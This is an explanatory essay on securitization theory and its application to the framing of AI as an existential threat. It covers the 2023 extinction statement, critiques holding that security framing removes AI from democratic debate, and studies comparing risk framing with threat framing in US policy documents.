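# Securitization theory and the framing of AI as an existential threat

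## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory is a framework in international relations that explains how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, chiefly Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, developed it in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and other scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. The size of a danger doesn't determine how a state responds to it. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out, yet since September 2001 governments have fought wars, suspended civil rights and run large surveillance programmes over terrorism while accepting road deaths as a fact of life. According to the Copenhagen School, for an issue to become a matter of security, somebody has to present it as a threat to survival and other people have to accept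 that claim. Securitization is the process by which they come to accept both the threat and measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Ordinary politics here means making decisions through open debate, trade-offs, legislation and review by courts.

Scholars have applied the theory to migration, drugs, epidemics and climate change, and more recently to artificial intelligence. They disagree about what happens when a government or a company persuades people that AI could destroy a nation or the human species. Some argue that decisions about the technology may pass from voters and legislators to officials and experts, while others argue that the claim may start a more intense dispute over who gets to decide. Both sides use the same few concepts, most of which date from two works of the 1990s.

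### Where the theory came from

During the 1980s, security scholars disagreed about what their field should cover. Traditionalists wanted to limit it to military force, while "wideners" wanted to add poverty, pollution, migration and many other issues. Buzan's book *People, States and Fear* (1983) helped the wideners by sorting insecurity into military, political, societal, economic and environmental sectors. According to Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, Wæver saw merit in the sectors but warned that a list that keeps growing ends up covering all of politics. He also wanted to know how any item had got onto the list.

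Wæver gave his answer in a 1989 working paper and more fully in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). He rejected two assumptions that he thought traditionalists and wideners shared, that security is a condition that exists before anyone talks about it and that more security is better.

Wæver challenged the assumption that security exists before anyone talks about it. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had noticed that saying some sentences performs an action instead of describing one. A bride who says "I do" is entering a marriage, not reporting on one. Austin's followers call such an utterance a speech act. Wæver argued that "security" works the same way. By uttering the word, a representative of the state moves a development into a special category and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Wæver wrote that something is, by definition,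 a security problem when elites declare it to be one, and he accepted that people in power can easily use the declaration for their own ends.

Wæver's model case was Eastern Europe in the Cold War. The communist governments feared their own societies more than invasion, so they could treat almost any contact with the West as a danger to the state and respond with police or, at the extreme, tanks. Western politicians who wanted change had to bring it about without provoking that response. West Germany tried to do this through détente, which reassured the Eastern governments and took away some of their excuses for repression. The aim, in a phrase Wæver took from Egbert Jahn, was to turn threats into challenges that ordinary means could handle. Wæver's own slogan was "less security, more politics!" He used the term "desecuritization" for moving an issue from security treatment back to ordinary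 politics.

Wæver interpreted the collapse of the Eastern governments in 1989 as the failure of a speech act, the declaration that security was at stake. Earlier crises had ended when a new leader called for order and rallied the elite behind him, but in 1989 nobody in the elite wanted that role. Wæver admitted that a theorist of speech acts should have foreseen the collapse and hadn't. The episode had a lasting effect on the theory because it showed that a claim about security can fail even when the people making it control an army.

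Wæver argued against the assumption that more security is better. He defined security as having a response to a security problem, and insecurity as having the same problem without a response. A society with no such problem does not think in terms of security at all. This is a better condition than security, but a society cannot reach it by adding more responses.

### The mechanism

In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde turned these ideas into a method for distinguishing securitization from ordinary political dispute. It begins with a securitizing actor, the person or body that makes the claim. Wæver's earlier essay had centred on the state, but the book also allows for bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. The actor points to a threat and to a referent object, the thing in need of protection, which must have a recognised claim to survive. The referent object is most often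 a state, but it can be an economy, a religious community, a species or a climate. A later extension of the theory, macrosecuritization, deals with claims on behalf of humanity as a whole.

Next the actor claims urgency, arguing that the problem is not only serious but must come before all others, because nothing else will matter if the referent object does not survive. The actor then offers a way out through an extraordinary measure, meaning an action that breaks or suspends the rules that normally bind decision-makers. For example, a minister goes through every step if she tells parliament that a hostile power is about to shut down the electricity grid, that the country cannot survive the winter without it, and that she must take over the grid companies tonight with no vote and no right of appeal.

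So far she has only made a securitizing move, which is an attempt to securitize the grid. Its success depends on the audience whose acceptance she needs. Buzan and colleagues write that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". If parliament rejects her argument, the move fails and the grid remains a matter for the energy committee. She can succeed before anyone has seized a substation, because the book does not require the actor to carry out the emergency measure. The argument only has to resonate enough to give the actor a platform from which such a measure could seem legitimate.

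Three circumstances, which the book calls facilitating conditions, make success more likely but do not guarantee it. *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory*, a student paper from E-International Relations, summarises them. The first is that the claim follows the usual pattern of a security argument, with a threat to existence, a point of no return and a way to escape. The second is the speaker's authority, since people will listen to a defence minister about missiles but not to a novelist. The third is whether people already fear the threat. It is easier to raise the alarm about tanks massing at a border than about something nobody has learned to fear.

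Buzan and colleagues also place issues on a scale. At one end are non-politicized issues, which the state takes no interest in and the public does not argue about. Politicized issues are part of public policy, so governments must make decisions and spend money on them, and people can dispute what governments do. At the far end are securitized issues. Issues can move in both directions. "Politicized" is a neutral term here, meaning that an issue has become a matter of open choice and public dispute. Depoliticization removes an issue from open choice, so that it seems already settled by necessity or expertise.

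The far end of this scale is ambiguous, and much of the later argument about AI comes from that ambiguity. In a passage that Critical Legal Thinking quotes, the book describes securitization as framing an issue "either as a special kind of politics or as above politics". An issue above politics is no longer debated, whereas a special kind of politics may be the most heated debate a country has. Some scholars therefore speak of the politicization of security, where the alarm draws in new people who want a say. The Copenhagen School mostly assumed that securitizing an issue narrows the space for contesting it, which is why its members generally prefer desecuritization. Baele and Thomson describe that narrowing as an assumption on which the theory rests, and it may not hold in a particular case.

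### Real threats and invented ones

In securitization theory, the analyst leaves it to others to judge whether a threat is real. Buzan and colleagues held that the analyst's job is to work out who treats which issues as existential threats, in what circumstances and with what consequences.

Calling a claim a securitizing move does not show that the claim is false. A government that declares an emergency performs the same act whether the threat is real or imaginary. One of Wæver's own examples is a real threat, a foreign army crossing a border. In the case of Iraq, the threat was imaginary. President George W. Bush convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable stocks of weapons of mass destruction, but Hussein did not have them.

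Wæver argued in 1995 against treating environmental damage as a security problem, though he did not doubt the damage. Most pollution is unintentional, he wrote, whereas security thinking developed around conflicts between hostile wills. Treating a problem as a security issue also brings in the centralised state, which is much better at repelling armies than at changing how millions of people heat their houses. It encourages people to look for a culprit abroad when they may be contributing to the problem themselves. He quoted with approval Buzan's suggestion that making producers, consumers and "taxmen" count environmental costs might do more good than arming the state with emergency powers. In Wæver's view, using the security label is a political choice, and a person can refuse it while taking the danger seriously. Some critics of the Copenhagen School make the opposite choice, arguing that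 the climate crisis is so dire that governments ought to securitize it to mobilise the resources it demands.

Securitization theory treats real and invented threats alike, so a citizen cannot use it to judge when emergency action would be right. Rita Floyd, a political theorist of security, has tried to fill this gap with "just securitization", an account of when securitizing is morally permitted. *Towards a Critical Securitization Theory* (Diskaya 2013) describes an early version of her account, which has three criteria. There must be an objective existential threat, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The referent object must be morally legitimate, which for Floyd means that it serves human well-being. The response must be appropriate to the threat. Floyd bases these criteria on consequences, asking whether securitizing the issue achieved more, or better, than merely politicizing it would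 have.

Floyd's test case was American environmental policy. The Clinton administration treated environmental damage as a security matter and gave the Department of Defense money to deal with it inside the military. Floyd judged that this mainly benefited the national security establishment, not the American people. The Bush administration then stopped treating the environment as a security matter but also dropped the issue, which she judged to be even worse, since neither people nor nature could gain from it. Desecuritization therefore does not always lead to a healthy public debate, because the issue may simply be dropped.

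Floyd's criteria restore the question of whether a threat is real, which the Copenhagen School had removed. Anyone who applies them to AI must first decide whether AI could in fact end a state or a species, which is hard to do.

### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement with a long list of signatures. The *Statement on AI Risk* reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It is probably the best-known claim that AI threatens human survival, and it is short enough to analyse phrase by phrase.

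The securitizing actor is the Center for AI Safety together with the signatories of its statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei. They had plenty of scientific and commercial authority but almost none of the kind that interested Wæver in 1995, because none of them could declare a state of emergency. In his model case, a government asks for permission to use its own exceptional powers, whereas the signatories were asking others to act. Several of them also ran the companies building the systems in question.

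The threat is "extinction from AI". The sentence does not specify the kind of AI or how it would cause extinction, though the press release refers to advanced future systems. The referent object is humanity, which is implied by the word "extinction" rather than named. This is a large departure from the usual referent object, the state. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war supplies the facilitating condition that AI alone might have lacked in 2023, because it links a danger many people had never considered to two that almost everyone already feared.

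The claim of urgency is weaker than it looks. In a full security argument, the threat takes priority over everything else. The signatories asked for it to be placed alongside two other dangers, and they specified no deadline or point of no return. "Mitigating" and "risk" are words an insurer or a safety regulator might use, and scholars have a separate term, riskification, for treating an issue as a lasting possibility of harm to be managed through precaution.

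The sentence offers no way out. It contains no measure, ordinary or extraordinary, such as a treaty, ban, licence or new agency. This was deliberate. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was short so as to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. In the press release he went a little further and spoke of guardrails, institutions and global action, with international cooperation over nuclear weapons as the precedent. All of these could come from ordinary legislation and diplomacy, and neither text requires anyone to break a rule.

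The sentence also doesn't name its audience, but the material around it offers clues. The preamble mentions experts, journalists, policymakers and the public (it was more than twice as long as the statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted). Hendrycks told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Michael Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the release, expressed hope that the statement would bring the subject into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. According to the preamble, the statement is meant to "open up discussion", which is an odd aim for a securitizing move if such moves close discussion down.

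The 1998 book defines a securitizing move as presenting something as an existential threat to a referent object, so the statement qualifies. But it is a minimal move because it proposes no exceptional measure for an audience to accept, and a person could sign it while wanting only more research funding. Anyone who claims that the statement securitized AI has to identify something that happened afterwards and the people whose agreement made it happen.

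### Who has to agree

Identifying the audience is the least settled part of the theory. In their long literature review, *'Securitization' revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) observe that securitization depends on the audience's assent, but that the founders said remarkably little about the audience. Wæver himself has conceded that "audience" needs a better definition.

Some of the trouble comes from Austin's distinction between what a speaker does *in* saying something and what the speaker brings about *by* saying it. A promise is an example of the first, since it exists once the speaker has made it and the listener has understood it, whatever the listener thinks of it. Persuasion is an example of the second and happens only when somebody is persuaded. Wæver's early essay treats security much like a promise, which leaves the audience little to do. The 1998 book describes an actor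 who argues and an audience that becomes convinced, and *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on ritual phrases in securitization, points out that this is persuasion. The two accounts do not fit together well. In an influential set of correctives published in 2005, Thierry Balzacq favored the persuasion account, giving the audience an active part and insisting that its response depends on the setting and on who holds power over whom.

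Researchers still have to identify the audience. Mark Salter has suggested that the general public, political elites, technical officials and scientists are separate audiences, each with its own expectations. They may disagree. Balzacq and colleagues cite Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, in which Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament. Roe distinguishes moral support, which Blair lacked, from formal support, which he had and which was enough to send the troops. Balzacq and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers someone to act.

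Securitization theory gives observers no clear way to tell whether the audience has agreed. A change of policy is possible evidence, which Nicole Jackson used in her work on trafficking in Central Asia, but policies change by degrees, and nobody has fixed how much change counts. The founders' own test is that an argument should gain enough resonance, but they give no way to measure it. Stritzel (2007) complained of "contradictory empirical applications", which are hard to avoid when the criteria are this loose. Two researchers can look at the same speech and the same law and disagree over whether anything was securitized.

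The same problem arises with AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most kinds of work), requires that "publics, legislatures, or relevant stakeholders" accept the threat and tolerate the extraordinary response. The "or" leaves unclear whose acceptance is needed when these groups differ. A legislature can pass nothing even though the public is frightened, or act while most voters are concerned with other things. The paper also predicts that talk of existential threat will struggle to gain acceptance where it conflicts with people's experience of AI at work, which would make acceptance vary even within one country.

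Opinion polls measure only part of what the theory requires. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The poll came before the statement, so it cannot show that the statement convinced anyone. It also measured only belief in a danger, not whether those Americans would have tolerated a suspension of the normal rules to deal with it. In Roe's terms, the result is at most a sign of moral support. Formal support would be something like a vote, a decree or a court's decision not to intervene.

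### Security without a declaration

All of this assumes that securitization starts with somebody saying something. Didier Bigo, a French political sociologist, doubts that it usually does. He thinks security works more through bureaucratic routine than through declared exceptions. He and Jef Huysmans are the leading names in what Croft, in *European non-traditional security theory*, calls insecuritization theory and other scholars call the Paris School. Baele and Thomson list examples of what he and like-minded researchers study: a border fence, the linking of a police database to one unrelated to security, regular meetings of professionals, and the founding of a specialist agency. Officials put migrants' fingerprints in the same system as criminals' fingerprints, and over some years people come to think of migration as a security matter, without any minister needing to announce that migrants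 threaten the nation's survival.

On this view, the Copenhagen School studies the wrong moment. Most securitization happens in offices before the dramatic speech, if there is one, and before any audience has accepted or refused anything. Balzacq moved partly toward this view. His later definition of securitization includes practices as well as words, and it requires only a "customised policy" to block the threat, where the founders required an exceptional measure. Balzacq and colleagues warn against separating Copenhagen and Paris too sharply, since many researchers now study speeches and routines together.

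The disagreement still changes what counts as evidence. A researcher trained on the 1998 book looks for a broken rule, while Bigo's students can find security in a rule that everyone is obeying. Their method catches things that the older one misses, but it is open to Wæver's old complaint against the wideners that if any routine that sorts people or goods by risk is a form of security, it becomes hard to name a part of government that isn't. An official who refuses an export licence on security grounds, under a statute that a legislature passed years ago after a full debate, has broken no rule and made no speech. On a strict Copenhagen reading, her refusal securitizes nothing, whereas Bigo holds that security consists mostly of refusals like hers.

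## The case that security framing removes AI from democratic debate

Critics of security framing think that when a government treats AI as a matter of survival, outsiders usually can't find out why an official made a decision, such as refusing an export licence, or argue with her about it. They consider this a loss even if the danger is real and the decision is lawful and good. Their case draws on the Copenhagen School's preference for desecuritization, and on an old argument behind it about who holds power in an emergency.

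### Wæver, Schmitt and the exception

Wæver wanted less security partly because elites can invoke it to get out of any argument they are losing. He wrote that pressing a ruling elite for unwelcome change is like playing against an opponent who can change the rules at any time. He quoted Thomas Hobbes, who held in *Leviathan* that whoever keeps the peace must also judge what threatens it and how to respond.

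Wæver also considered security a conservative idea because it defends whatever exists, whether or not that deserves defending. A government that protects its country's lead in AI also protects the handful of companies that hold the lead, including features that voters might have wanted to change. Wæver borrowed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's point that entering a war is a political decision, but a state at war must follow the logic of war, in which victory replaces the original aim. If the same holds for a declared AI race, citizens might get to debate whether to enter it, but officials would then judge every proposal by whether it helped to win.

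Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, held an earlier version of the idea that an emergency lies beyond the rules. In 1922 he wrote, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception". Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt* treats this line as a first step in his critique of liberal faith in the rule of law. A constitution sets rules for normal times, but somebody has to decide when times are no longer normal, and Schmitt thought that person held the real power. He also believed that a political community cannot exist without distinguishing friends from enemies.

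Hansen (2012) reports in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that several scholars find Schmitt at the core of the Copenhagen School's idea of security. On their reading, securitizing AI means handing it to whoever decides on the exception, and probably naming an enemy as well. But Wæver took only his concept of security from Schmitt. His concept of politics follows Hannah Arendt, who thought that politics happens when people who differ meet as equals to debate and act together. He prefers desecuritization because a Schmittian decision leaves citizens no room to do this.

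Michael Williams, one of the scholars who stress the theory's debt to Schmitt, thinks that the audience restrains the sovereign, since a speaker who needs agreement has to persuade people. Hansen replies that accepting a security claim is "a leap of faith". The audience agrees to suspend the rules that might have let it find out whether agreeing was wise.

Wæver allowed that responsible people will occasionally have to securitize something "in order to block the worst", and he conceded that all politics closes off some options. Someone who holds his position can therefore accept emergency action against a particular danger from AI while opposing security as the usual way of governing it.

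### How the debate would narrow

A short deadline helps determine who makes decisions about AI. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) applies to AI a point that the American scholar Elaine Scarry made about emergencies in general. People assume that they can either think or act, and since they must act, "thinking must fall away". Legislation is slow by design, with hearings, drafts, amendments and votes, and then review by courts. In January 2024 *Time* reported that Dario Amodei expected human-level AI within two to three years. A parliament that believed him would have seen little point in a bill that took three years to pass. It would have turned to people who could act at once, such as a president with existing export powers or a company able to switch off its own model.

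Secrecy then makes the decision hard to contest. Hansen writes that securitization brings a right to keep information from the public, so people may fail to mobilise against a measure they would have opposed if they had known the facts. Suppose an agency finds that a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and restricts access to it. Publishing the full test might reveal how to make the virus, so the agency has a good reason to classify it. Citizens then cannot tell whether the test was careful or sloppy, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

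The circle of people involved also shrinks, often in small steps. Davutoğlu, in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* (2026), notes that the United States has not nationalised its AI companies, but defence units experiment with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), federal agencies seek early access to new systems, and security officials consult company executives. She argues that together these steps tend to bring coordination by the executive branch, classified evaluation and less transparency. *Securitization, Technology and Transformation of Warfare*, a project description from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), similarly observes that decisions in security states move into informal networks and bureaucracies that the public doesn't see. Hansen adds that some security practices become so settled that officials no longer have to justify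 them, which leaves opponents with no public claim to challenge.

Finally, in ordinary politics AI safety competes with privacy, cheap electricity, jobs and authors' rights, and voters can say how much of one they would give up for another. Presenting AI as a threat to survival stops them from weighing these trade-offs. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues make the related argument that people who dwell on existential threats draw attention away from how AI may affect the distribution of labour.

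Secrecy probably does the most lasting damage. A legislature can correct a decision that was hasty or ignored privacy, as long as somebody can see how officials reached it.

### When only experts can judge

Cybersecurity went through much of this before AI did. In 1998, Buzan and colleagues considered the Pentagon's warnings about hackers and concluded that the issue was too isolated from other security issues to need its own theory. In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) judged that governments had since succeeded in securitizing cybersecurity. Their evidence included a presidential commission under Bill Clinton, a national strategy under George W. Bush and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre in Estonia.

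Hansen and Nissenbaum use the term "technification" for presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve, while assuming that the technology serves a neutral purpose on which everyone agrees. They found this especially marked in cybersecurity. Experts can then raise the alarm while appearing to stand apart from politicians and their quarrels. When speakers securitize and technify the same issue, Hansen and Nissenbaum write, they make a "double move out of the political realm".

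Hansen and Nissenbaum's case study is Estonia in 2007. The government decided to move a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and many ethnic Russians protested. Police arrested 1,300 people and one person died. Attackers then flooded Estonian websites with traffic, bringing down those of the president, the parliament, news outlets and the two largest banks. The *New York Times* called the attacks the first real war in cyberspace, and an Estonian official described them as a kind of terrorism. According to Hansen and Nissenbaum, the government's account in the international media did not include the Russian minority's grievances. Treating the attacks as terrorism denied them any legitimate political purpose and left computer experts to strengthen the systems and trace the culprits. The securitization succeeded only in part. NATO sent specialists and later adopted a cyber defence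 policy, but it did not treat the attacks as military action against a member.

AI has the features that made technification easy in cybersecurity. Hansen and Nissenbaum noted that cyber warnings relied on chains of disaster that had never happened, which gave authority to anyone qualified to speak about the unknown. Extinction caused by AI has never happened either. The subject is also hard for outsiders to learn, and military and business secrecy hide much of it. Technification treats political questions about AI as engineering questions. For example, engineers can judge whether a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards) works, but they have no more right than anyone else to settle how much misuse a society should tolerate so that many people can use a powerful model.

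Hansen and Nissenbaum observe in the same study that openly securitizing an issue draws public attention to what governments do in the name of security, which gives opponents something to challenge. A technical procedure gives them much less. This counts against the simple version of the critics' case, because a minister who talks loudly about extinction may be less of a problem for democracy than a panel of specialists that meets quietly every month. Hansen and Nissenbaum also warn against mistaking technification for desecuritization. Buzan and colleagues wanted issues to return to "the ordinary public sphere", which does not happen when an issue passes from generals to engineers.

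### Who gets to use the models

Most of this reasoning is general, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026) applies it to particular decisions about AI. Louise Marie Hurel wrote the commentary for RUSI, a defence and security think tank in London, in response to two American measures of June 2026. One was a directive that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The other was an executive order under which developers voluntarily let the government examine certain models before anyone else outside the company. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

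RUSI's commentary accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials, but objects that a narrow group in the United States increasingly decides who may use these models, when and on what terms, using criteria that outsiders cannot see. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers come from a published law. The commentary describes three consequences of the American approach.

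- **Fragmentation.** Companies and governments each invent their own tiers of access, without common published criteria or a clear way to appeal. Some security researchers don't understand what kind of access a company has given them. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators and does not define it, so the people who are supposed to check the models may be badly placed to do so.
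- **Exclusion.** Every country except the United States is on the wrong side of the gate. Allies have learned that they can lose a frontier model overnight, which gives them a reason to build their own or to adopt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the most popular are Chinese, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.
- **Capture.** The word usually describes an industry that has gained control of its regulator. Here it means that a government shapes what companies offer, one company at a time. A firm that Washington has just labelled a supply-chain risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request, and a firm that wants government contracts may not wish to.

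Capture is the best supported of the three as an effect of security framing, since the government's leverage comes from its security powers and contracts. Fragmentation is harder to attribute to security framing, because by RUSI's own account companies were already improvising their rules of access in 2019. The push for national AI was also under way before June, as Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. Foreign users never had a vote in Washington, so they lost access and bargaining power rather than democratic control.

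The commentary uses "securitisation" more loosely than Buzan and colleagues did, since it identifies no audience that accepted a claim about survival. Much of its evidence is the kind Bigo looks for, such as Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also describes an overlooked trade-off within security policy. Officials who concentrate on the most advanced models may neglect dull but effective protections such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing.

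As a remedy, RUSI proposes shared, published standards for access, which bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could help develop. Hansen and Nissenbaum's warning applies here too, because companies and specialists who write the standards among themselves may technify access without returning it to politics. Publication would help, because people could then read the criteria and dispute them.

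### A future that nobody chose

People can also lose their say over AI by coming to believe that its future is already fixed. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues examined 31 English-language texts on AI, most of them published in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They attributed thirteen to enthusiasts, ten to "catastrophists" and five to critics of both camps, while the other three presented several views. The writers included computer scientists, investors, company heads and journalists. The study does not examine security policy, and its sample contains no statutes or defence strategies.

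Garibay-Petersen and colleagues took their approach from the German historian Reinhart Koselleck, who argued that some political concepts help bring about the future they appear to describe. They found that enthusiasts and catastrophists share some assumptions about time. Both see AI advancing quickly along a single path, towards salvation or ruin. Citizens who accept this picture can adapt to the technology or try to soften its effects, but they can't choose a different direction. It also hides the people who did choose a direction. The researchers concede that the agenda may well come from outside democratic politics, but they argue that developers set it, rather than AI itself.

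Garibay-Petersen and colleagues examine texts that include the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. They object to such statements being made on behalf of humanity as a whole, because AI harms some groups far more than others. A group has to be able to name itself before it can organise, and the word "humanity" does not distinguish the groups most harmed from everyone else.

The paper cited GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic and unfamiliar programming problems as reasons to doubt short timelines, but later models have overcome most of those weaknesses. The political argument still partly holds, because an accurate forecast of AI's capabilities doesn't settle who should own it or where people should use it. But if progress is fast, time really is short, and critics can't attribute all of the urgency to rhetoric.

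The paper indirectly supports the case against security framing. It shows how writers describe the future but doesn't measure whether any parliament debated less as a result. It also finds talk of inevitability among enthusiasts, who mostly want less regulation and are not asking for emergency powers. A government could therefore stop using security language and still tell citizens that they have no choice about AI.

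### Was there any democratic control to lose?

The hardest objection to the critics is that voters weren't making these decisions anyway. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it for disinformation. As RUSI recounts, the company set the stages itself. In 2026 Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to find flaws in their own software. No legislature voted on either decision. If a president now overrides a chief executive on grounds of security, power passes to someone voters can at least remove. On this view, security framing might even increase democratic control from a very low level.

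Critics' best reply is that, even if there was little democratic control of AI to lose, security framing prevents it from developing. Securitization theory places issues on a scale from non-politicized through politicized to securitized. Decisions that a company makes alone and unnoticed are non-politicized, which is bad for a democracy but easy to change. Once a journalist reports what the company is doing and a member of parliament drafts a bill, the matter is political. If a government has securitized the issue, however, the journalist and the member first have to show that the emergency is exaggerated, and Hansen explains why they may never get the information they would need. Davutoğlu warns that if security institutions take charge of frontier AI before civilian rules have matured, the public may find the results difficult to contest later.

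This reply depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and perhaps no bill would have passed. In Floyd's study of American environmental policy, the government neglected the issue after it left the security agenda. Companies also keep secrets, and their chief executives don't face elections. The reply is most convincing where legislators had already started work, as they had in Europe. The EU's AI Act lets officials demand documents from developers and test their models, and the articles that grant these powers are public.

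## The case for handling AI as a risk within ordinary regulation

The EU's AI Act borrows much of its method from the laws that cover lifts, toys and medical devices. The maker has to work out how its product could hurt people, reduce the danger, keep records and show them to officials who ask. These duties apply without anyone declaring an emergency. Supporters of this approach think a government can take even a danger of mass death from AI seriously and still deal with it through legislation, inspection and appeal. To make that case, they need a way to talk about grave dangers without invoking enemies or survival, and scholars of climate policy had already developed one.

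### Threats and risks

By 2012 some scholars were arguing that risk had become the new security. They said governments now took exceptional measures against dangers that were merely possible, rather than waiting for a threat to survival, and that these measures became permanent. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, replied that this view conflated two kinds of argument.

Corry uses the term riskification for arguments that present a danger as a risk, by pointing to the conditions that make harm possible. Describing a danger as a threat instead points to a direct cause of harm, such as an army or a terrorist cell, and the natural response is to defeat it. In a town on a flood plain, for example, the council can reduce the risk by moving houses away from the river and widening old drains, but some chance of a flood will always remain. Corry called the result of riskification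 "second-order" security politics, because it deals with the conditions behind a danger, and he associated it with long-term precaution.

Corry insisted that riskification is separate from securitization, rather than a mild form of it, and has its own advantages and dangers. Many later writers use his term without accepting this. Mees and Surian (2023), in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens*, follow earlier work by Thomas Diez and colleagues in placing riskification and "threatification" on a single continuum of securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, write of "risk-based securitization". The distinction matters for AI because, if riskification is a weak form of securitization, a country that sets up an AI safety regulator has already taken a step towards emergency rule, whereas if Corry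 is right, the regulator is an alternative to it.

Researchers distinguish risk framing from threat framing by looking at words, people and tools. In the scheme Mees and Surian use, a document leans towards risk if it refers to probability, resilience and uncertainty, assigns the work to risk scientists and insurers, and relies on models and risk assessments. It leans towards threat if it refers to urgency, survival and defence, and involves soldiers, police and surveillance equipment.

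### One danger, three arguments

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add ordinary politics as a third category. They adapt their scheme from *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023), a study of how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for climate change.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about harm | Something will directly harm a valued referent object and may destroy it | Certain conditions could lead to harm to something that people can govern | People can measure, adapt and modify the thing in question |
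| Aim of the response | Defend the referent object against an outside threat | Govern it better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading it off against other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions, including safety margins | Trade-offs |

An AI model might help somebody make a biological weapon. A minister who treats this danger as a threat announces that a particular group is close to using a model to release a lethal virus, and she asks for the power to stop them. She can use that claim to justify seizing the model, classifying everything her officials know about it and acting without a court order.

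A regulator who treats the same danger as a risk doesn't need to identify a particular group. She argues that AI models are making a rare skill more common, that nobody can predict who will misuse it, and that the possibility of misuse will last as long as the models do. So she asks developers to limit what their models can do in biology and companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders, which would protect people abroad as well. She can also add a safety margin by requiring these safeguards while a model is still some way short of being useful to an amateur.

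In ordinary politics, a legislator wants to know the drawbacks of the safeguards. A model that refuses questions about viruses is less useful to vaccine developers, and screening makes legitimate DNA orders slower and more expensive. Parliament might accept a slightly higher chance of misuse in return for faster medical research. The minister could not agree to that trade after saying that survival was at stake. The regulator would be uneasy about it, because a safety margin is supposed to hold even when someone has a good reason to reduce it.

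The scheme is better at classifying arguments than measures. The minister, the regulator and the legislator could all support the same law on DNA screening for different reasons, and a researcher could not tell from its text whose argument had prevailed.

### Threat and risk in American documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who both work for a non-profit concerned with global catastrophes, applied the scheme to 25 texts about AI in the United States. The texts came from government bodies, from technical organisations and individual experts, and from the press, chiefly CNN and the *New York Times*. The researchers marked passages with thirty codes, labels such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. They used software to count how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

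These writers usually discussed regulation in connection with risks and almost never with enemies. "Risk" appeared 1,135 times, about three times as often as "threat". "Regulation" appeared alongside "risk" 66 times, "threat" seven times and "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared alongside "adversary" 18 times.

The sharpest contrast is between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codings in the report and 1.60 percent of those in the order. "Regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. The report also refers to China 696 times.

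Even so, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the order as riskification rather than ordinary politics, because Biden handled AI differently from risks that may look less severe and named national security as something at stake. They class only two of the 25 texts as ordinary politics, including a 2024 State Department text that mentioned neither threats nor future risks.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the contrast. Security bodies may talk about threats because that is their job, while departments that write rules talk about risks. Or the language may follow the party in power, since most of the threat-oriented documents came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-oriented ones from Biden's. The researchers call the evidence for the party explanation inconclusive, and the date of the commission's report may weaken it further. Their article dates the report to 2019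 and cites the commission's interim report of that November. But the commission published a far longer final report in March 2021, and 696 references to China would fit that document better. If the figures do come from the final report, a leading example of threat language appeared when Biden was already president, which would strengthen the case that the type of institution matters more than the researchers' party explanation implies.

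This study cannot show how common security language is in American policy. The researchers searched government websites for documents that discussed AI alongside national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so they were bound to find plenty of all three. They also compared a security commission with an order full of instructions to regulators, which made a wide gap between the two likely.

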